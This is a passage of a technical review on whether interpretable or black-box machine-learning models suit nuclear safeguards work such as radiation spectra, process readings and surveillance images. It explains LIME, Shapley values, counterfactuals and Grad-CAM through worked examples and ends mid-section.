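Recent tests on tabular data mostly support Rudin, with some large exceptions. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but only by a limited amount. It also describes a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that the Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up one curve per input, each of which a person can inspect, competes well with XGBoost and random forests. That comparison comes from the model's own software documentation, so it isn't independent.

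*XNNTab* (2025) reports exceptions. It scores models on seven datasets from 0 to 1, penalising both misses and false alarms. The gap was small on one dataset, where the decision tree scored 0.735 and the best black box 0.751, but large on another, where they scored 0.448 and 0.638. The interpretable neural network introduced in the paper scored 0.634 on that second dataset. However, its developers ran the test themselves, and a network whose parts have readable labels may still be too complex for an inspector to follow.

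The choice among readable models can matter as much as the choice between a readable model and a black box. In the same results, a simple weighted sum (logistic regression) beat the decision tree on one dataset by 0.701 to 0.645 and lost on another by 0.358 to 0.932. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. No method was reliably best on the 79 classification datasets, and they could not predict which would win from a dataset's size, balance or complexity. They tested no black boxes, so the study can't show how readable models compare with them, but it does suggest that a team that tries only one decision tree hasn't adequately tested whether a readable model would work.

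None of these comparisons used safeguards data. Based on them, a team can reasonably expect an interpretable model to lose little accuracy on a table of process measurements, but the loss could be large, and the team can only find out by testing.

### Images, spectra and free text

Rudin's objection is weakest for images. A rule such as "pixel 40,112 must be brighter than 0.6" is short but explains nothing, because a single pixel has no meaning. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains for images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them. She suggests using a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It identifies a sparrow, for example, because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. A similar network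 might identify a cask by its lifting lugs, but images from a dim fuel hall differ from photographs of birds, so someone would have to test it there.

A model that scores free text using a list of weighted words is easy to read, but it gives the same score to "company A sold pumps to company B" and "company B sold pumps to company A". The direction of the sale may be what matters most to an analyst of nuclear trade.

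Radiation spectra are a more mixed case, because physics supplies some of the structure that pixels lack. One readable method, non-negative matrix factorization, describes the normal background as a sum of a few template spectra. It then checks whether adding a template for a suspicious isotope improves the fit:

alarm value = 2 × (misfit with background only − misfit with the isotope added)

*Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jones, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) shows a spectrum for which adding caesium-137 gives an alarm value of 36.8, above the threshold of 21.6. A specialist could explain that to an officer in two sentences. The newest version of the method also detected sources better than several commonly deployed methods at low false-alarm rates, though the team did not compare it with a neural network.

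Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has since made that comparison in *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (Bachleda, Minar and colleagues, 2026). The study used simulated data from a detector moving through a city, with sources so faint that every method missed many of them. With just under one false alarm allowed per hour, the best network correctly identified 29.5% of the sources and the template method 26.3%. With stricter limits on false alarms, the networks did slightly worse than the template method. Jones and colleagues give one false alarm in eight hours as an example of a working limit, so a service with a limit like that might well find the template method more accurate as well as easier to interpret.

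Even the template method can be harder to interpret than it looks. Jones and colleagues warn that the templates may not be interpretable, because different starting guesses can produce different templates from the same data. Their version also refits its background every ten minutes, so an auditor reconstructing an alarm will need the templates in use when the alarm occurred.

A team can also choose an option between a fully readable model and a black box by building a neural network and restricting what it may learn. French researchers have done this for monitors that warn workers about plutonium and other artificial alpha emitters in the air. These monitors draw air through a filter and measure the energy of the alpha particles coming off it. Ordinary monitors add up the counts in set energy windows, a method that needs a well-calibrated detector. Natural radon also leaves alpha emitters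 on the filter, and their signal spills into the region where plutonium appears, so the monitor must estimate and subtract radon's share. Roblin, Baccou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explainable Deep Learning Model for Radioactive Contamination Detection in Atypical Atmospheric Conditions* that dust from dismantling work distorts the spectrum, which makes the estimate wrong and sets off the alarm when there is no plutonium.

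In *Interpretable neural network for airborne alpha radioactivity monitoring in decommissioning sites conditions*, Roblin, Dougniaux and colleagues (2025) describe a partly isotonic network, whose output can never fall when certain inputs rise and everything else stays equal. If one of those inputs were the count in the plutonium region, a higher count could never make the network less likely to indicate plutonium. Most of the network remains too complex to interpret, but a safety officer can rely on this property in every case. Roblin, Dougniaux and colleagues accept that such constraints can reduce performance, but don't say by how much. The loss should be small if the physical assumption behind the constraint is right, and could be large if it is wrong.

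For video, a team can also split the job between a neural network that detects objects and a readable rule that decides what to flag, such as any cask that moves on a night with no entry in the operator's declaration. An inspector still can't see how the network identified an object, but can check the result by looking at the image.

### Choosing a model in practice

A fair comparison starts with several readable models and at least one black box, all trained on the same data with similar care. Rudin objects to comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network. Billa and colleagues found that modern methods that search for the best small tree take longer to train, but a safeguards team that trains a model once a year can wait. The team should also check that its trained model is still simple enough to read. Walker (2024) asks, in the slides *Improving Machine Learning Explainability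 with a Graphical User Interface*, how much one would have to explain to get from an input to an output. A straight line requires explaining two numbers and a very small tree two splits, but a network requires explaining every weight and connection. By this measure, a tree with 400 splits is much closer to a network than to a very small tree.

The team should compare the models at the threshold it will use. An average over all thresholds could favour a model that is worse at that one, and the spectra results show that the ranking can change. The simplest way is to decide how many false alarms the inspectors can handle, set each model's threshold on separate data to produce that many, and keep the thresholds fixed during the test.

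The test data should come from sites and periods not used in training. Readings an hour apart at the same pump are nearly identical, so if a team splits the hours at random between training and testing, a model can score well just by matching each test hour to a neighbouring hour in the training data. Agarwal and colleagues kept whole periods separate, and their random forest's accuracy still ranged from 82.5% to 92.3% depending on the period. For the period with the lowest score, it had classified 100% of its training data correctly. One input, a bearing temperature, mostly followed the seasons, and fouling was more common in winter, so the models may have partly learned the time of year. For a cask detector, the team should hold back at least one whole facility and one refuelling period for testing.

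After that, the team should choose the more complex model only if its advantage is large enough. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless it is absolutely necessary, and that it probably never is. That is too strict for surveillance images, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on those who favor the black box. Before the test, the team can write down how large an advantage would justify the extra work of explaining and reviewing a black box, such as three more diversions detected in every hundred. Otherwise, the team will be tempted to justify whatever gap it finds.

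### Ninety-six detections against ninety-four

Suppose a team tests two models for spotting diversions in process data. The black box gets one set of 100 simulated diversions and detects 96. A short decision tree gets another set of 100 and detects 94, at the same false-alarm rate. The black box seems to be two percentage points better, but either score could have been a little higher or lower with a different 100 diversions. The standard error, which is the typical size of that random variation in the difference, is

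√(0.96 × 0.04 / 100 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 100) ≈ 0.031

or about 3.1 points. A rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from the tree being 4 points better to the black box being 8 points better, so the test does not establish a gap. It doesn't establish that the models are equal either, and a loss of 8 diversions in 100 would be serious. If the scores stayed at 96% and 94%, the team would need about 900 diversions in each set before the interval excluded zero.

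The team could do much better by giving both models the same 100 diversions, because then neither gets an easier set. The results might look like this:

| | Tree detects | Tree misses |
|---|---|---|
| Black box detects | 94 | 2 |
| Black box misses | 0 | 4 |

The 98 diversions on which the models agree say nothing about which is better. If b is the number that only the black box detects, c the number that only the tree detects, and n the total, the standard error is

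√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

which comes to 1.4 points here, less than half the earlier figure. The improvement depends on the two models finding the same cases hard. If they had no misses in common, b would be 6 and c would be 4, and the standard error would be 3.2 points, no better than before.

Even with the paired test, 100 diversions are too few to show reliably which model is better. The models differ on only two cases, and the black box got both right, but two tosses of a fair coin land the same way half the time. Six cases out of six would be fairly convincing, since six tosses land the same way only about 3% of the time. At two such cases per hundred, the team would need about 300 shared diversions to get six, compared with about 1,800 in separate sets.

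The team can also use the pairing to see which two diversions the tree missed. If both were slow removals over many weeks, the team could add a running total to the tree's inputs, retrain it and test it on new data. Rudin describes this kind of improvement from New York, and it might close the gap altogether.

### When real cases are scarce

These calculations assume that the 100 diversions are independent, but simulated diversions rarely are. If the team wrote five scenarios and ran 20 variations of each, a model that misses one variation will tend to miss others from the same scenario. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 100 diversions are equivalent to about 21 independent ones. The standard error in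 the separate-sets example would rise from 3.1 points to about 6.8.

Real records can be misleading in the same way. Idaho had about 46,000 fouling records, but they were hourly readings, and an episode that lasts a month produces hundreds of them. The number of separate episodes is what matters. For several other pump faults, Idaho had only one episode that had shut a pump down, which was too little to train on. Diversions are much rarer than pump faults. A team with records of five real diversions could use them to detect a gross failure in a model, but not to choose between these two models. A model that detects 96% of diversions would find all five about 82% of the time, and one that detects 94% would do so about 73% of the time.

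Simulation can supply any number of cases, and in radiation detection it is often the only practical source. Bachleda and colleagues note that real measurements are expensive, limited by safety rules and often lack a reliable record of what was present. But running more simulations only makes the comparison between models more precise for simulated data. If the simulator's noise is slightly too smooth whenever material goes missing, a flexible network may learn to detect the smoothness and score higher for a reason that won't exist at a plant. A tree could learn the same flaw, though an engineer reading its splits would have a better chance of noticing. The simulator can also favour a readable method, for instance if its developers used the same isotope templates that the method looks for.

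A team can reduce these risks by holding back whole scenarios and by having people who did not build the simulator write a second one. It should measure false alarms on real data, since months of data from ordinary operation are easy to get. It can also ask an operator to stage a few events, such as moving an empty cask without telling the inspectors.

If the comparison is still inconclusive, the tree is the better default for flags that people can check in other ways, because everyone who has to defend a flag can read the rule behind it. If missing even one diversion would be very serious, the team could run both models and have a person review anything either one flags. That would catch at least as many diversions as the better model alone, but it could nearly double the false alarms, and inspectors would need time to check them.

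## Explaining a flag raised from measurements

A team that picks a neural network over a decision tree will need post-hoc explanations for the network's flags, especially when the input is a gamma-ray spectrum or a week of tank readings that few people can check by eye. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals all work by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the scores, so a team can use them on any model it can run, including one whose supplier won't disclose how it was built.

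### One radiation alarm, four scores

Suppose a model at a border crossing gives each lorry a score from 0 to 1 and flags any lorry that reaches 0.80. It uses two features. Feature A is the number of counts in the uranium-235 energy window, a narrow band around 186 keV (thousand electronvolts) where that isotope emits its strongest gamma ray. Feature B is the total count rate, meaning the counts at all energies during a pass of fixed length.

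In an invented example, a lorry produces 240 counts in the window and 5,000 in total, and the model gives it a score of 0.90. Background alone averages 100 counts in the window and 2,000 in total. To see what each feature contributed to the score, an analyst replaces one or both with their background averages and runs the model again.

| Features kept from the lorry | Window counts | Total counts | Score |
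|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 2,000 | 0.10 |
| A only | 240 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| B only | 100 | 5,000 | 0.20 |
| Both | 240 | 5,000 | 0.90 |

A removed feature is replaced with its reference value, which here is its background level. Feature A clearly matters more than B, but its effect depends on the total. It adds 0.40 to the score when the total is at background level and 0.70 when the total is high. LIME and Shapley values are two ways of reducing these varying effects to one number per feature.

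### How LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the idea that even a very complex model may behave almost like a simple weighted sum for inputs close to a single case. The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as bands of neighbouring energies in a spectrum.
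2. Make many variants of the case by removing parts at random and putting reference values in their place.
3. Run the model on every variant and record the score.
4. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. Variants close to the original count most.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the parts to the scores, making the total of weight × (model's score − fitted score)² as small as possible. Limit the sum to a few parts so that people can read it.
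6. Report the fitted coefficients as the explanation.

The lorry has only four variants, counting the original. If the weight halves each time a feature is removed, the best fit is

score ≈ −0.03 + 0.60 (if A is kept) + 0.30 (if B is kept)

LIME therefore gives coefficients of 0.60 for the uranium window and 0.30 for the total rate. The fit also predicts an impossible score of −0.03 for plain background, because the variant furthest from the lorry has the least weight. If the weight falls tenfold with each removed feature, the coefficients become 0.67 and 0.37. The kernel width sets how quickly the weight falls. It has no correct value, so the analyst has to choose one and record it.

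A weighted sum can also be the wrong kind of explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this type. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the variants and showing the user the result. They also note that the chosen parts can't express some reasons. For example, removing patches of a photograph can't explain a model that labels every sepia-toned picture "retro". Similarly, if a detector's calibration drifts and every peak moves slightly, no list of important energy bands would show a reviewer that the whole spectrum had shifted.

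Because LIME generates its variants at random, its explanation can also change from one run to the next. *Assessing the Accuracy of ML Explanations for Model Credibility* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2020), a set of slides from Sandia, lists this instability among the weaknesses of current methods. Using more variants reduces the instability, and saving the random seed lets an auditor reproduce the explanation exactly.

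### How Shapley values share out the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the lorry's score and the reference score. The analyst adds the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the score when it joins, and averages over every possible order. For feature i, the share is

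φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S keep their real values. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

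With two features there are only two orders, and each counts for half:

share of A = ½ × (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.55

share of B = ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25

The shares add up to 0.80, the difference between the reference score of 0.10 and the lorry's 0.90. An analyst can therefore tell a colleague that the lorry scored 0.80 more than background, with 0.55 due to the uranium window and 0.25 to the total rate. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the difference between the scores.

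The full calculation quickly becomes too large, because a set of n features has 2ⁿ subsets. A spectrum divided into 64 bands would need more than 10¹⁹ runs of the model. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that calculate or approximate Shapley values for machine-learning models. One of them, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a random sample of subsets and fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but it takes the weights from Shapley's theory, so the analyst does not have to choose a width. For the lorry, the sum must match the scores for "neither" and "both" exactly and the other two scores as closely as possible, which again gives 0.55 and 0.25.

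### The same alarm against a different reference

An officer may also want to know how this lorry differs from naturally radioactive cargo, such as a load of ceramics. Suppose such a load typically produces 200 counts in the uranium window and 2,750 in total. The analyst uses those values in place of background.

| Reference | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
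| Background | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Naturally radioactive cargo | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The leading reason has changed from the uranium window to the total count rate, although the lorry, model, score and threshold are the same. The uranium window is less distinctive in the new comparison because natural minerals often contain radium-226, which emits a gamma ray at almost the same energy as one from uranium-235. The lorry has 140 more counts in the window than background but only 40 more than a typical load of ceramics, while its total count rate is still well above both.

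Both sets of shares are correct, but they are calculated against different references. An officer told that the alarm was "mainly due to the uranium window" would probably be more suspicious of the driver than one told "mainly due to a high total count". An explanation that omits the reference is therefore incomplete, and it lets anyone who can choose the reference afterwards get the reason they prefer. The service should choose the reference before it uses the model and state it every time, for example "compared with ordinary mineral cargo". For border alarms, ordinary cargo is a better default than background because the officer already knows that the lorry is radioactive and needs to know whether it is unusual.

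### The smallest change that would remove the flag

A counterfactual explanation tells the reviewer how little would have had to be different for the model not to raise the flag. If x is the flagged input and f(x) its score, the analyst looks for the input x′ that is closest to x and scores below the threshold:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.80

Here d is a measure of distance, which the analyst must choose. For radiation counts, a sensible choice is the size of the change divided by the normal random variation. That variation is √240 ≈ 15 counts in the lorry's uranium window and √5,000 ≈ 71 in its total count.

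This example assumes that the score changes at a steady rate when one feature changes and the other is fixed. With the total at 5,000, reducing the window from 240 counts to 100 lowers the score by 0.70, or 0.005 per count. The model would not have flagged the lorry at 219 window counts, a drop of 21 counts, which is 1.4 times the random variation. With the window at 240, the total would have to fall below 4,250, a drop of more than ten times the random variation. The counterfactual is therefore "with 21 fewer counts in the uranium window, the model would not have flagged this lorry".

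Neither set of Shapley values shows how marginal this flag is. If the lorry's true average is 240 counts, about one repeat measurement in ten would fall below 220 through random variation alone. A second pass takes a few minutes, and a sensible officer would order one before doing anything more drastic.

Counterfactuals don't require a reference, but they can be unrealistic. If the search can alter every energy bin freely, it may find a pattern of tiny changes that no real cargo could produce. The analyst should allow only changes with a physical meaning, such as a weaker source or thicker shielding.

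### Isotope identification and known physics

Gamma-ray spectra are good for testing explanation methods because physicists already know which energies each isotope emits. If a model reports caesium-137 and the explanation highlights 662 keV, the explanation agrees with standard nuclear data tables. But Jeon, Kim and Moon (2023) observed that researchers had applied these methods to very few deep-learning models for identifying isotopes.

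*Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification* (Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues, 2023) describes an early team's use of saliency mapping, which calculates how much the score would change if the count in each energy bin rose slightly. The map correctly highlighted 662 keV for caesium-137, but for americium-241 it showed nothing at 60 keV, where that isotope has a strong, clearly visible line. The model identified americium almost perfectly, so the fault was probably in the explanation. A reviewer who relied on the map could have rejected a correct result.

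Bandstra and colleagues then compared saliency mapping with LIME, Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM, which uses signals from a network's last convolutional layer. They simulated one-second spectra from sodium iodide detectors searching a city. Each spectrum contained either background alone or one of 24 kinds of source, from hospital isotopes to weapons-grade plutonium. They trained a network on 20,000 spectra of each kind and tested it on 5,000. It chose the right category 30.9% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing among 25 categories. The team had deliberately made the task hard, and in some spectra barely 1% of the counts came from the source.

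All four methods highlighted 662 keV for a caesium-137 spectrum that the network had identified with 98.7% confidence. For thallium-201, a medical isotope that emits mostly at 40–80 keV, only LIME and Kernel SHAP highlighted a sensible region, 60–80 keV. The saliency map was scattered across the whole spectrum, and Grad-CAM highlighted energies below 40 keV. Bandstra and colleagues suspect that the very high counts at low energies distort saliency maps and Grad-CAM, which both rely on small changes in the network's signals. LIME and Kernel SHAP gave nearly identical results, and they recommend Kernel SHAP because it has fewer settings to tune.

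Unshielded weapons-grade plutonium is easiest to recognise from the 60 keV line of the americium it contains, but shielding absorbs that line and leaves a group of lines at about 350–400 keV. Kernel SHAP also highlighted broadly the right region in each of two spectra, one unshielded and one shielded. A specialist could use these explanations to show why two alarms for the same material look so different.

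How the analyst removes part of a spectrum mattered a good deal. Common software fills a missing patch of a photograph with an average colour, but filling a band of a spectrum with the spectrum's average count creates a feature that no real source would produce. Bandstra and colleagues instead inserted the same band from an average background spectrum, scaled to keep the number of counts unchanged, and this gave the most stable scores. Because the counts stay the same, their explanations describe the shape of the spectrum and can't attribute any of the result to the total count rate, which was the leading reason in the second lorry comparison.

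The same team devised a method it calls a counterfactual, though the method contrasts two isotopes instead of finding the smallest change that would alter the result. The analyst explains the network's score for each isotope, then removes what the two explanations have in common. In one test, the network gave 88.5% to iodine-131, the true source, and 9.0% to barium-133. Both have their strongest line near 360 keV, where the detector can't separate them. The contrast highlighted 600–650 keV, a region a specialist would want to check because iodine-131 has a line at 637 keV and barium-133 has none there.

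In another test, the source was xenon-133, but the network gave 84.3% to thallium-201. The contrast showed that low counts at 90–100 keV had weighed against xenon, probably because shielding had changed the spectrum. Because the researchers knew the right answer, they could see that the network needed more training on shielded sources. An officer who didn't know the source would have received a plausible physical reason for the wrong isotope.

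### Work from 2026

*Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* (Emmons, Truax and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,600 real spectra from nuclear forensics research at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The spectra were recorded with germanium detectors, which separate nearby energies far better than sodium iodide detectors do. Analysts had already measured the peaks, so the models took a list of 359 peak sizes as input and predicted which of 65 isotopes were present.

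On 123 newer spectra, XGBoost found 92% of the isotopes that were present, and 92% of its identifications were correct. Standard commercial software found 97%, but only 68% of its identifications were correct. XGBoost therefore gave fewer false positives but missed more isotopes, a trade-off that safeguards staff might not want.

The explanations suggest where the accuracy came from. Niobium-97 has a half-life of about 72 minutes and usually appears because zirconium-97 is decaying into it. For one niobium identification, SHAP attributed large shares of the prediction to niobium's own peak and to zirconium's peak at 743 keV. Using both peaks is physically sound and helped prevent false positives, but in one case the peak search missed the zirconium peak and the model failed to identify the niobium.

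This kind of reasoning can lead a model to report an undetectable isotope because isotopes that usually occur with it are present. Yttrium-93 appeared in only about 3% of the spectra, usually alongside other short-lived isotopes. In one sample without detectable yttrium, the models reported it anyway, and SHAP attributed this mainly to strontium-91, zirconium-97 and sodium-24, none of which decays into yttrium-93. The models had learned which isotopes tend to occur together in this laboratory's samples, but material from a smuggler or a State's undeclared process might contain a different mixture. A specialist who saw the SHAP explanation would have good reason to look for yttrium's own peak before accepting the result.

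*Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026), from the same laboratory, tests how well a network trained on simulated spectra identifies isotopes in real ones. The researchers trained the network on 1.4 million simulated spectra covering 32 isotopes and tested it on real measurements from handheld detectors. It correctly identified 75.4% of the spectra from a lanthanum bromide detector. They then adapted the network using unlabelled real spectra, so that it would represent real and simulated spectra in similar ways, and accuracy rose to 90.4%. For three spectra, they used SHAP to show how the basis for the network's predictions had changed.

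| Isotope present | Highlighted before adaptation | Highlighted after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium-40 | A 32 keV X-ray from the detector itself | The correct line at 1,460 keV |
| Uranium-233 | Mainly peaks from contamination with the uranium-232 decay chain | A fainter feature of uranium-233 at 93 keV |
| Plutonium-239 | A 603 keV peak, which led it to report antimony-124 | Plutonium lines at about 345, 375 and 413 keV |

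A border service would see potassium-40 constantly. The network identified it correctly only 17% of the time before adaptation and 83% afterwards. The team could see from the low accuracy that something was wrong, and the explanation suggested what it was. This is the strongest evidence so far for using attributions on spectra, because the explanation exposed a fault much like the one in the husky and wolf program.

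SHAP has also given sensible results for neutron detection, which matters because plutonium emits neutrons. *SINAPSE* (2026) presents a network that uses the shape of a detector's electrical pulse to tell neutrons from gamma rays. The network's average SHAP values were largest in the tail of the pulse, between 25 and 75 nanoseconds, where physicists expect neutron and gamma-ray pulses to differ.

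The highlighted energies and times mostly match known physics, but the researchers chose most of the examples. None of these studies reports how often an explanation highlights the right line across thousands of ordinary spectra, and Lalor and colleagues say a fuller SHAP analysis is still needed. A match with physics also doesn't establish fidelity, which requires separate tests. For now, the evidence supports using SHAP to find faults during development and to show a specialist where to look, but not to confirm an identification.

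### Process readings that should agree

Readings from a working plant are harder to explain than spectra because a problem often shows up as a mismatch between two readings. Suppose a plant moves liquid from tank 1 to tank 2, and a model monitors both levels. Normally, neither level changes between transfers, and during a transfer tank 1 falls by 50 litres and tank 2 rises by 50. One night tank 1 falls by 50 litres but tank 2 doesn't rise, and the model's score goes from its usual 0.05 to 0.90.

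If the reference is a quiet hour, Shapley values assign the whole increase of 0.85 to tank 1, because tank 2 behaved just as it would in a quiet hour. If the reference is a normal transfer, they assign the whole increase to tank 2. A reviewer would be told either that tank 1 fell or that tank 2 didn't rise, but the reason for the flag is that the two changes don't match.

Smith and colleagues identified a similar weakness. They made synthetic data in which two classes differed in how their features were correlated, and they warn that most explanation methods assume the features are independent. Their slides also show that LIME's sampling can produce unrealistic combinations of correlated features. For example, a variant of a plant's readings might show liquid flowing through a closed valve. The model was never trained on anything like that, so its score for the variant may be meaningless.

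A better solution is to give the model the mismatch as a separate feature, calculated as the fall in tank 1 minus the rise in tank 2. The explanation then becomes "50 litres left tank 1 and did not reach tank 2", which an engineer can check against valve records and samples. The analyst should also group readings by instrument and by hour before dividing the score among the groups. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can make sense of an explanation with hundreds of contributing features, and ten instruments read every minute produce about 100,000 readings a week.

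### Material accounts

Material accounts usually need no LIME or SHAP, because the rule is a sum that people can read. At the end of each accounting period, an evaluator calculates the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a uranium plant reports 120.0 kg, 80.0 kg, 75.0 kg and 121.0 kg. The material unaccounted for is 4.0 kg. If the four figures have independent standard errors of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 kg, the standard error of the result is

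√(0.6² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.29 kg

An evaluator who flags anything above three standard errors, or 3.9 kg, would flag this balance. Shapley values would only repeat the arithmetic, since in a plain sum each figure's share is its difference from the reference, with a minus sign for shipments and closing inventory. If the reference is the previous period, the shares show which figures changed but not which one is wrong. Breaking down the variance is more useful. The closing inventory accounts for almost half of it (0.81 out of 1.67), so measuring that inventory again is the best next step.

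The inspector needs to account for the whole 4.0 kg, but a counterfactual could mislead people into thinking that less is in question. If the closing inventory had been 0.2 kg higher, there would have been no flag, so a plant manager might conclude that only 0.2 kg needs explaining. That figure is only the distance to the threshold, and 3.8 kg would still have been unaccounted for.

When a model looks for slow losses across many periods, inspectors may need an attribution to show which periods raised its score. They can then go back to the measurements and records for those periods.

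### Cause, intent and whether the flag is right

An attribution shows which measurements contributed to a model's score, but not what in the cargo or the plant produced them. If counts in the uranium window raised the score most, they could have come from uranium-235, from radium or from higher-energy gamma rays that lost energy on the way to the detector. A specialist would look for other gamma-ray lines to find the cause. Lines at 144 and 205 keV would support uranium-235, while one at 609 keV would point to the decay products of radium. Similarly, a leak, an unrecorded sample, a faulty level gauge or a diversion could each have produced the readings from the two tanks.

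SHAP also produces explanations for false positives, and their shares add up just as they do for correct identifications. Emmons and colleagues note that SHAP values don't depend on whether an identification is correct, only on how the model's output for one sample differs from its average. A supervisor should therefore not accept "SHAP confirmed the result" from an inspector. SHAP can support a statement such as "the model relied mainly on the 1,460 keV peak", but someone still has to establish that the peak is real and comes from the cargo.

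These methods cannot show intent, because none of the inputs in these examples records what anyone knew or planned. Even correctly identified highly enriched uranium could be a licensed shipment with the wrong papers. A report that says the model "detected concealment" because shielding had weakened the low-energy lines adds an accusation that the measurements do not support, since lead shielding is also ordinarily used to transport sources safely.

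## Explaining a flag raised from images, video or documents

Most reviewers can check a picture of a cask by eye, but not a gamma-ray spectrum. An explanation of an image flag therefore mostly needs to direct them to the right part of the picture and show what else the model might mistake for a cask. Similarly, reviewers can check a claim about a document by reading the passage behind it. For both images and documents, the items that the software never showed anyone are much harder to account for.

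### Boxes around objects

A bounding box is a rectangle that an object detector draws around something, with a label and a score, such as "cask, 0.83". Brookhaven National Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories adapted one widely used detector, YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), to surveillance review. The box is part of the model's own output, so reviewers don't have to check whether a separate explanation method reconstructed it correctly. It shows what the model detected and where, but not which features of the picture led to the label. A detector can also assign only the labels it was trained on. If "drum" isn't one of them, the detector will either miss a drum or label it as something else.

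*Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* describes a plan to add tracking, which links the boxes in successive pictures. A flag could then describe a whole movement, such as a cask leaving the pond and reaching the door half an hour later. But when pictures are minutes apart and the hall holds two similar casks, the software may link the wrong boxes, so the inspector should also look at the pictures between the first and last.

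The IAEA has built a system of this kind for CANDU plants, which use a Canadian reactor design. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) reports that it detected cask transfers from the ponds to dry storage far more accurately in tests than the usual motion detection. The system puts its flags into the IAEA's review software and can create a report template filled in with predefined activities. That saves time, but it puts the model's label into a draft report before anyone has checked it. The inspector should confirm each entry from the footage, preferably from more than one angle. The review software makes this easy because it plays synchronised video from several cameras (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021, *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*).

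### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Many image classifiers score the whole picture without drawing a box. Engineers often use Grad-CAM to produce a coloured overlay, or heat map, for these classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues developed Grad-CAM for pictures in 2017, and Bandstra and colleagues later tried it on spectra.

The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM first calculates a weight for each map k:

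αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the model's raw score for "cask", Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight is how much the score would change if the pattern became slightly stronger in one cell, averaged over all cells. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative results with zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

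In an invented example with two maps and four cells, map 1 has a weight of 0.5 and map 2 a weight of −0.5.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The software stretches this grid over the picture and colours the bottom left most brightly. Real grids are larger but still coarse. ResNet-50, a common image network, produces 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 cells from a standard-size picture, so a smooth-looking overlay is made from only 49 numbers.

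Adding the maps together hides which patterns produced each value, which is what the reviewer most wants to know. The 1.5 at the bottom left could come from a pattern that matches lifting lugs, one that matches reflections on a wet floor, or several weak patterns at once. A heat map shows where the model responded but not what it responded to. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same parts of the dog. Similarly, one would expect a bright patch over a cask both from a network that recognises casks and from one that recognises the yellow trolley beneath them.

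The overlay also hides which cells lowered the score. The top-left cell did, but it looks the same as the top-right cell, which had no effect. Common software also rescales every heat map so that its brightest cell gets the strongest colour, which can make a picture with a score of 0.05 look as striking as one with 0.95. A team can avoid this by using one fixed colour scale and printing the score beside the picture.

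Heat maps are most useful when they highlight something that should not have affected the result. If the bright patch covers the maintenance lights, the team has probably found a fault like the one in the husky and wolf program. The team learns much less from a patch over the cask, and would still need to use randomisation tests to check that the map depends on what the network learned.

### Similar pictures and named concepts

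Software can also show the reviewer the training pictures most similar to the flagged one. The network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the software compares two lists a and b by calculating

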